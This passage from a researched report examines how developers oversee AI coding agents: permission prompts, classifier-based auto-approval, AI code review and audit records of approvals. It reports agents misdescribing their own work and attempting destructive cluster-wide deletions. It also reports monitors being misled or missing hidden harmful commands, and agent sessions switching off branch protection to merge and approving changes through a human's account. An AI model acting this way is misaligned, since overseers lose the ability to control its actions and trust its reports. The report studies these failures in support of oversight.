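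The sample is also uncertain, because the time limit removed about two-thirds of the social media responses that had passed the basic checks, and some of those may have been genuine. The main results pointed in the same direction in both recruitment channels, but in the social media group alone, some of the estimates behind the incident finding were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix of habits when they interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access. These are also self-reports, but they suggest that many people look harder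 at requests that seem dangerous, which works less well when a harmful command looks routine.

### A thousand prompts for each one worth refusing

Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's developer sees 100 prompts a day and one action in 1,000 would do harm. She would see a harmful request about once every ten working days, which makes it hard to stay attentive. At ten seconds a prompt, she would read for nearly three hours to find it. That could be time well spent if the command would delete the customer database, but only if she is still reading carefully when it appears.

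People pay less attention to a signal that keeps turning out not to matter, an effect psychologists call habituation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about prompts over time. One interviewee said that approving everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In pre-screening for the small user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

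People can read every permission prompt carefully and still approve almost all of them. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove that they have stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they engage more with plans. They may also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe one can still be a bad way to do the task.

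Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention. The testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

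Habituation could explain that drop, although people who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from the start. The testers weren't risking their own projects, which could have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. The exact percentage may not apply to everyday work, but 13.6% is so far below what a dependable safeguard needs that only a very large error would change the conclusion.

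The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983, which she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI agents similarly weakens the attention and expertise people need to supervise them, though much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

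Suppose a better model cuts harmful requests from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so the developer now sees one every 100 working days. If her catch rate falls from half to a tenth as a result, the number of harmful actions that get past her falls from five to 0.9 per 10,000 prompts. She is much safer with the better model, but almost all of her safety now comes from the model and very little from her answers to the prompts.

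Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some reviewed each action, some relied on a model, and some wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The policies stopped less overreach than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask", and humans then approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

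### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps individually and interrupt more. According to The Decoder's coverage of the study, users with around 750 sessions automatically approved all actions in more than 40% of sessions, about double the share among new users. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

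Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The study's text, which The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also mentions a simpler explanation. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some people may just have changed the settings to suit themselves once they knew the product. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions probably also trusted it more to begin with.

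When an agent is rewriting the wrong page, a developer can reasonably rely on interrupting it instead of approving each action, because they can stop it after a few edits and restore the files. This works poorly when a single command does all the damage, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, before anyone watching could have understood what was happening.

### Letting a model answer the prompt

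Vendors have responded by having a model answer most approval prompts instead of the user. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, though sessions run by scripts still start with manual approval.

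Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode decides which actions to check. It doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and reverse those edits with Git. It sends shell commands, internet requests and changes outside the project folder to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

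The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user.

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which only handles requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing model allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the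 other three.

Both companies have published error rates from their own tests:

| Product and test | Dangerous actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, actions from real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code auto mode, artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not applicable |
| Codex Auto-review, artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

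The 17% figure is the most realistic because it comes from actions Claude had actually attempted, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the branch's history, but the person who made the request would know what she had meant.

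In Anthropic's later test with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. Adding the testers' reviews to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

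An outside test was less favourable. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave agents 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request could do harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% for an agent without an approval step. For both the agent and the classifier, they used different models from the ones Anthropic supplies, so the result is better evidence about the method than about the product as sold. The two setups also differed in other ways.

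The method often misses harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. In another 102 tasks, the researchers hid a deletion or overwrite inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks. The researchers then replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated container. Caper gives a model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed, and undoes the effects if the model rejects them. This reduced the share of tasks with harm to 6.9%. Caper can't take back a message that has left the container, so the researchers turned off the container's network access.

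Neither vendor presents its model as a complete replacement for people. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead Auto-review, which never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox.

Many developers weren't reviewing actions carefully before a model began checking them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered whole programming languages, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, a model's checks are an improvement even if it misses some dangerous actions, because realistically they would otherwise have had no check. Someone who reads every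 prompt closely has less to gain and might lose some protection.

Automatic approval doesn't stop agents from attempting harmful actions. Inside Anthropic, auto mode flagged Claude's attempt to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It also flagged deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors that were training models.

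### What would persuade developers to grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four overlapping groups:

- **Reliable (66%).** The agent gets the work right, checks it and remembers how the project works. One respondent wanted it to understand "my codebase, not just code".
- **Observable (35%).** The agent shows what it does and why, and asks instead of guessing. One person wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log".
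- **Bounded (34%).** The agent works within firm limits.
- **Reversible (19%).** The developer can limit or undo the damage, for example with checkpoints or a sandbox.

At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of the answers. People expressed these wishes partly because they were asked about autonomy. Among the 90 people who also named one thing they would fix or add, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for a single improvement. Mentions of visibility fell from 28% to 14%, while mentions of reliability stayed above 60% on both questions. Some of the difference may be because the second question asked for only one thing.

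The answers don't show that people would give an agent more freedom if it had these features, or that they would make better decisions about it. Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether prompts that preview an action's effects lead developers to review more closely or only make them more confident. One respondent, whose words gave the researchers three of their four categories, would accept broad freedom for an agent that could hardly cause "a large, silent failure".

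## Reviewing the code that agents write

When the bicycle shop's agent finishes the orders page, a colleague can catch its mistakes before the change is merged into the main code. Programmers on many teams reviewed one another's code this way long before agents existed. Agents have made review harder to keep up, because they write more code than people can read and sometimes nobody on the team can explain it.

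### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer works mainly from the diff. How much it helps depends on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake at the bicycle shop | What the diff shows | What the reviewer needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Page two repeats the last order from page one | A small slip in one line | Time to work through the logic, or a test |
| The agent built an endless scroll instead of pages | Working code for the wrong feature | The original request |
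| The agent deleted old_orders.csv against the rule | The deletion, if Git tracks the file | The rule |
| The agent said it had loaded the page but hadn't | Nothing | The session log, or a look at the page |

Reviewers often missed mistakes of the first kind even when people wrote all the code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises two older studies at Microsoft. In one, most review comments concerned style, minor improvements or questions about the author's intent. The other concluded that reviewers seldom caught deep logic errors, and that reviews did more to spread knowledge and keep code easy to maintain.

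Reviewers also get worse as the amount of code grows. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study by the software company SmartBear of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which found that reviewers caught far fewer defects after 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, or when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. Within those limits, a review of 1,000 lines takes at least three sittings and about two hours or more.

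### More changes, and larger ones

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about code review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results. Half of the respondents said that developers opened at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had become larger. Code review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents. Reviews had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

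CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that their reviewers can't keep up. A survey for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of bugs, instead identified the main bottleneck as debugging, understanding and maintaining code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Both surveys may be right that people are struggling with the volume, but neither is a neutral source on where they are struggling most.

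Activity data also suggest that reviewers have more to do. *The Greenfield Privilege*, an essay in defence of code review, cites figures from the analytics company Faros on 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks but merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. They merged roughly 1.6 times as many pull requests per completed task, so reviewers' work grew much faster than the number of tasks completed.

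In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood what the code was meant to do but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the system's design and how far any damage could spread. These answers are self-reported, and respondents may have overestimated how well they used to understand their colleagues' code.

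Some teams have changed what they ask of reviewers. A team at Google Cloud stopped commenting on the style of agent-written code that it expects to throw away. Each of its pull requests now comes with an AI-generated guide to what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. Reviewers in distant time zones can approve a change on condition that the tests pass, which avoids a 12-hour wait. The guides probably help reviewers find the important lines, but a reviewer who relies on one may miss a risk it leaves out.

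### When the author can't explain the change

A reviewer who doesn't understand some code would normally ask the person who wrote it. In manager.dev's *The "I don't know, Claude wrote this" pandemic*, a reviewer spends 15 minutes on a pull request with more than 1,000 new lines, gives up and calls the engineer who submitted it. The engineer can't answer a basic question about the design because Claude wrote the code. The article carries advertising for CodeRabbit, but the complaint is older than the article. In a 2025 essay that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the programmer Simon Højberg wrote that reviewers had become "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last".

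Willison advises developers not to submit code they haven't reviewed themselves. If the shop's developer follows this advice, her colleague's review will be the second check on the code instead of the only one.

The colleague could also ask an agent to explain the code. It can read the whole repository in minutes and will often give a good answer. But Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes describe their own work inaccurately, so somebody has to check the explanation against the code. If the developer discussed her reasons for the change only with the accountant, the agent may not know them either.

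Teams may also lose some shared understanding when developers no longer need to ask each other questions. Willison quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher on how one developer used to change another's storage code. She had to read it, ask questions and perhaps coordinate with a third team. Ronacher accepts that much of this was wasted time, but he wrote that "this friction synchronizes people", because some of it was how developers found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

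Responsibility also becomes less clear. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

### Treating passed tests as proof

Reviewers who can't follow every line look for quicker ways to decide. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, all but one of whom used agents several times a week. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits before giving the agent a prompt, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Agent-written code was difficult to review, and one shortcut was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather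 than perfect oversight.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all 17 had some experience with agents, so the interviews can't show how common the shortcut is. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced developers to find oversight harder.

The shortcut can miss mistakes because a test checks only what its author thought of. If the shop's test only confirms that page one lists twenty orders, it won't catch page two repeating the last of them. If the agent also wrote the test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test. For example, an agent that mistakes "could we paginate?" for a request for an endless scroll will write passing tests for scrolling.

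Even so, tests can be a better check than reading. Willison argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change, and a good test runs again on every later change. Before the agent starts, the developer could write her own test that no order appears on two pages. If the agent then misread her request, the test wouldn't repeat the mistake. She would have to stop the agent from editing the test, though.

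### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

The team that develops Claude Code has gone further than most in reducing what people read. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. In October 2026, Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, described the path of a typical change:

1. **Checks before the pull request.** Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, a program that looks for common faults in code. A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it.
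2. **Required automated checks.** These include tests on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. **Bug review.** Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
4. **Security review.** This is a separate pass. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. **Approval according to risk.** A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person.
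6. **Merge queue.** The checks run again with the change applied to the latest main code, since another change may have arrived in the meantime.
7. **Gradual release.** Anthropic's employees use the change before everyone else. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, and they can switch the feature off or revert the code.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists parts of the code that a person must review, including billing, the program that updates Claude Code, and the files that control automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Willison noted that in July two members of the Claude Code team told an audience they still reviewed critical changes manually and relied more on automation for the outer layers of the product.

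Agents also do much of the work that follows a review. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent on the team will often fix a failed check, resolve a conflict with the main code or address a reviewer's comment. The pull request may already have gone through one round of corrections by the time its author returns to it.

### Which numbers decide whether people can read less

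Wang's stated goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in incidents or reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). The team counts the human approvals and comments on each pull request and measures how long it waits for a person. It also tracks the rates of reverts and incidents, because repairing what bad code broke could use up the time saved on reading.

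From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

The figures don't show that the new review process caused the improvement. Models improved over the same months, and the extra pull requests may have been smaller or safer. The count of reverts also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and faults that the team fixed with a later change.

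The team has had to limit its reviewing agents. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review in one night. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, paddo reports. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. The team turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer and drops any new prompt, tool or model that doesn't raise the score. These tests are a good way to avoid missing the same fault twice, but they can only cover faults that were discovered.

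Anthropic sells parts of this process to others. With *Claude Approvals*, a team writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve them. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest is used. The bicycle shop could require a person to approve changes to its payment code but not to its stylesheet. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of an automated review at $15 to $25, so reviewing ten pull requests a day would cost the shop $150 to $250. Selling these products gives Anthropic a commercial reason to present its own process as a success, although it has also published some unflattering details.

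### What practitioners object to

Some developers find automatic reviews tiring to read. *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews* (mergesort, 2026) parodies a review in which Claude responds to a change to a single piece of text with praise, two potential bugs and a security observation. It suggests adding a REVIEW.md file with instructions for how Claude should review. In LeadDev's survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged, so pointless comments take up people's time that the tool was supposed to save. People who see many pointless comments may also start to skim them, as they do with permission prompts.

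Others object that the people who want to abolish human review are working in unusual conditions. *The Greenfield Privilege* argues that such proposals come either from vendors or from greenfield projects, which start with no old code and where nobody is teaching anybody. One of its examples is a talk by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI about a million-line project in which people neither wrote the code nor reviewed it before it was merged. *Agentic Code Review* similarly distinguishes a side project that only a dozen people will ever run from a ten-year-old business system that a team has to maintain.

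The objection applies to Anthropic only in part. Claude Code is a widely used product, but its makers can release a change to their own colleagues first and switch it off within minutes. A hospital or a bank may not be able to test a faulty change on its own staff as safely. InfoQ also reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. A team can perhaps manage without one while its agents and tests work well, but if the agents can't fix a failure, engineers would have to learn the code while trying to repair it.

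### How reasonable changes damaged Basecamp 5

Reviewers usually look at one pull request at a time, so they can miss a fault that appears only when several are combined. David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH) co-founded the software company 37signals and created the programming framework Ruby on Rails. Near the end of work on Basecamp 5, the company's project management software, he thought designers could program with agents because they knew what features they wanted.

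He later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that many of the resulting pull requests could perhaps have been justified individually, but "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers repaired it by hand. At the Rails World conference in September 2026, he said that twenty or thirty changes had each looked reasonable but together left the design looking like Swiss cheese. Pipeline Mag's *37signals' Basecamp 5 Passed Every Pull Request Review, Then Broke* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, collects these remarks from the podcast and from people who attended the conference. Its headline goes a little further than he did, because he said that the changes looked reasonable, not that a reviewer had checked and approved them.

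Something similar could happen at the bicycle shop. One agent adds a date-formatting function to the orders page. A week later, another agent adds a nearly identical function to the invoices. Each change is short and correct on its own, so both pass review. A third agent that needs to format a date then finds two patterns to copy. When the accountant asks for a new date format, somebody has to change it in several places and will probably miss one.

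DHH doesn't conclude that designers should stop using agents. He told Fridman that things were "quite different now", and he expects better models to avoid the problem. The programmer Jared Smith disagrees. He thinks that using a stronger model to write each pull request doesn't help with the real failure, "which is that nobody owned the aggregate".

DHH has a point, because a better agent might find the first date function in the repository and reuse it. That would prevent much of the duplication before review. But an agent that gets one designer's request still has no information about what the other designers will ask for next week. Somebody has to decide how the parts should fit together and be able to refuse a harmless-looking change that doesn't fit. That person could use an agent to search the whole repository for duplicates.

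Reviewing each change separately also misses some faults. Pipeline Mag cites a study that compared 6,774 merged pull requests by agents with 5,044 by people in the same repositories. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, and the agent that wrote the change also made nearly 70% of those fixes. Agents and people may have worked on different tasks, so the gap may not reflect skill alone. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should expect more faults to remain in agents' merged code than in people's.

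### The case for ending human inspection

Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that people should stop reviewing most code. His argument has three parts:

- **Agents can do the job.** They can look for defects and security holes, enforce a consistent style, and explain changes to the team. An agent can consider the full tests and history of the code, and it can fix a fault as well as report it.
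- **Human review of agents' code gives false assurance.** The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so a reviewer who doesn't have time for real scrutiny approves it. The faster agents write, the longer the queue and the worse the reviews.
- **The costs now exceed the benefits.** Developers at large organisations have spent 10–15% of their working hours on review. As agents find more of the defects, fewer remain for a person to catch, but the person's time costs as much as before.

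The second part is the most convincing. Respondents to LeadDev's survey read most of the code but often don't fully understand it. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the paid testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. Code reviewers have more time than those testers did, but tired reviewers may not add much either.

The first part needs better evidence. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems in open-source programs. Agents solve more than 80% of its tasks, which shows that they can write code that passes existing tests, but not that they can spot what is wrong with code that already passes them. His claim that humans add little also depends on how many defects agents miss, which he doesn't measure.

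Bronsdon (2026) agrees with him, but less cautiously. In *My Robot Army*, he tells readers that they "should not be reading the code" unless a failure would be truly critical, though he wants a model from a different family to review it.

### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Bronsdon's condition addresses the main weakness in having agents check agents. In LeadDev's survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. If two reviewers each miss one fault in five, for unrelated reasons, only one fault in 25 gets past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, one in five still gets through, and adding more copies of the same reviewer doesn't help. With two models from the same developer, the share missed is probably somewhere in between.

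Monperrus acknowledges this risk. He suggests using several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change goes ahead. He also wants reviewing agents to report when they are uncertain.

paddo's main objection to Anthropic's process is that every reviewer in it is Claude. The votes don't solve this, because the voting agents only judge the bugs that other agents have reported. They can remove a false alarm, but they can't add a bug that every searching agent missed.

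paddo has a second model, such as Codex, Grok or Gemini, review changes after Claude. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, 51 of these reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. Claude then checked the new findings:

- In 45 of the 51 reviews, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real.
- In 29, it found a serious one. These included a refund that the system counted twice and a way for one user to read another's files.
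- About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from about ten changes, one of which accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Developers had sometimes added code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs weren't in the code Claude reviewed. The logs also don't show whether a second review by Claude would have found some of the same bugs. In paddo's separate coding tests, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time. That supports the idea of lasting blind spots, though these tests involved writing code rather than reviewing it.

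Understanding Data's *AI Code Review* cites a comparison by Osmani in which four AI reviewers flagged 617 places in code. Of these places, 93.4% were flagged by only one reviewer. The tools clearly look at different things, but two tools would also rarely raise the same false alarm, so the share of real faults that only one tool can find is probably lower than 93.4%.

A newer model from the same developer can also help. The vendor Tenki describes a bug in Claude Code that Claude Opus 4.6 would have missed in review but the later Opus 4.7 could have caught. The advice to use a different model is therefore sensible and fairly cheap to follow, but the evidence doesn't show how different the model has to be.

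A human reviewer will miss many subtle errors that an agent finds, but she may know that the accountant can't work with an endless scroll. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* divides the work in roughly this way, with agents searching for faults and a person judging whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Researchers could measure how much she adds by planting known faults, including misread requests, in real changes and comparing what agents catch alone with what they and she catch together.

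### Deciding which changes need a person

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person. Anthropic requires a person to review billing changes. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payments, access rights, database structures and interfaces shared by several teams. Most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends their work to a human reviewer until their record improves.

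Sorting changes by risk works only if teams can reliably tell which changes are risky. Spotify used to identify them partly by size and complexity thresholds, but Pipeline Mag reports that these stopped being useful once agents wrote the code. A one-line change to a shop's refund rules can do more harm than a thousand new lines on a help page. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny, and only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

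Few organisations could tell if they had cut human review too far. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that reached production, while 30% said it tracked how much AI it used. Anthropic can stop reducing human review if reverts or incidents rise, but a company that counts neither would not learn of a problem until customers complained.

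## Approval records when agents act through human accounts

A team that requires a person to approve a change may later have to show that a person did. On GitHub, the evidence is an entry that lists an account, a version of the code and a time. An agent working through a person's account can leave exactly the same entry, so the entry alone doesn't show that the account's owner made the decision.

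### Why organisations want two people to agree

Separation of duties means nobody has enough access to misuse a system alone. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck shouldn't also be able to prepare it.

At the bicycle shop, a developer who could change the refund code on her own could send refunds to herself, or make a mistake that nobody else would see before customers did. If a colleague has to approve the change, she would need his help to commit fraud, and he might catch the mistake. A required test adds some evidence that the code worked before it went live.

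Auditors can't watch every change as it happens, so they rely heavily on records. Under the US government's manual for auditing federal computer systems, which includes GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026), they inspect a selection of changes for evidence that each was tested and approved before it went live. An organisation can make an urgent fix before the usual review and tests, but it has to complete them soon afterwards. If it is too small to split every duty between people, a supervisor can review the work or check the logs later.

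Pull requests suit auditors because they keep most of the evidence about a change in one place. GitHub's *Demonstrating end-to-end traceability with pull requests* (2023) lists the request for a change, its evaluation by people and tests, its approval and its deployment. Some companies' policies also require separation of duties. GitLab's *Change Management Policy*, for example, requires approvers who didn't work on the change.

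SLSA's *Source* sets security requirements for organisations that produce software. At its highest level, two "trusted persons", both human, must agree to every change to a protected branch. An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates code libraries, but only if it authorises the robot for a defined purpose. An agent that approves a change through a colleague's account meets neither definition.

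### Three people and many agents

The London startup Bashi AI ran into this problem in September 2026. It builds software that helps credit funds assess borrowers, which involves reading confidential financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected these documents, so it was preparing for SOC 2, an independent audit of a company's controls. Companies are expected to authorise, test and approve changes. SOC 2 doesn't require a second person's approval, but Bashi AI chose to offer this as its evidence.

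In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined how well that evidence held up. He is the company's technical lead and works with two software engineers. All three used Claude Code, and Manji ran many sessions in parallel. Some wrote features, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another did the merges. The agents had no accounts of their own and mostly worked through Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the branch protection settings.

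Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests. Manji linked 657 of them (84%) to agents, though only 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. He attributed the other 428 to agents because they came from his account, and agents opened nearly all the pull requests from that account. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so he could check only the 342 more recent pull requests. For 330 of them, he found the command an agent had used to open the pull request.

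### Testing every merge against the rule

Manji wrote a script that reads GitHub's records and tests each merge against two conditions:

- **Approval.** Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact version that went in, and the approval still stood.
- **Passing check.** The required test had also finished on that exact version before the merge, and its latest run had passed.

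The exact version matters because code can change after a review. Suppose the developer's colleague approves the orders page at noon, and the agent adds a commit at one and merges the branch at two. The pull request shows an approval, but nobody approved the version that customers will use. GitHub can automatically cancel an approval when new commits arrive, and it did so 106 times at Bashi AI between 28 September and 16 October.

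GitHub was supposed to enforce both conditions on the main branch. Manji tested them separately because GitHub can't block a bad merge while someone has switched off the branch's protection, but the merge still appears in the records.

He left out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates code libraries. Until 27 September, administrators could merge without approval, and only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions. Over the next five days, 41 of 59 merges did. From 3 October, the protection stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main branch complied with the rule.

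### Why 71 agent approvals don't mean 71 missing decisions

All 263 merges had an approval on GitHub, but GitHub didn't show whether a person or an agent had submitted it. Manji searched the transcripts for approval commands and matched them to GitHub's entries. Of the merges, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) rested only on an approval from Manji's account, and agent sessions had submitted all of those. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried an agent marker, so one agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed two people agreeing.

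Manji decided on some of those 71 merges himself and had a session submit his decisions. He left others to sessions that he had told to review the code critically. Both kinds of approval look the same on GitHub, and he kept no record of which was which. The transcripts show that an agent issued a command but not who decided that it should, so nobody can now work out how many of the merges were made without a human decision.

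The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts don't prove that a person reviewed the code closely. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of these approvals.

Even when a person clearly made the decision, GitHub can record a conditional approval as an ordinary one. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise be accepted as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. Manji recommends putting such conditions in a request for changes, because the merge rule treats a conditional approval as a full one.

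Studies of public repositories face the same difficulty. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, analysed 29,585 pull requests linked to coding agents, mostly from mid-2025. Automated accounts carried out just 54 of the merges, and in 33 of those a person had reviewed the change first. But the researchers identified agents by account type or name, so they would have counted all of Manji's agents as human. The real share of merges by agents could be much higher. They also point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in their data.

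### Where the rule failed or didn't apply

Any session that used Manji's account had his administrator rights, so the agents could change the protection settings. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with the help of its own subagents, and restored it. Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and changed the setting back ten seconds later.

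From 30 September, while the team was fixing security problems, scripts repeatedly switched off the protection just long enough to merge a change. The team had recorded this as an emergency procedure, so the agents weren't necessarily acting against anyone's wishes. Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into protected branches broke the rule. Thirteen got approval afterwards, but four never did. An auditor could accept late approvals under a proper emergency procedure, but would have more reason to object to the four merges that were never approved.

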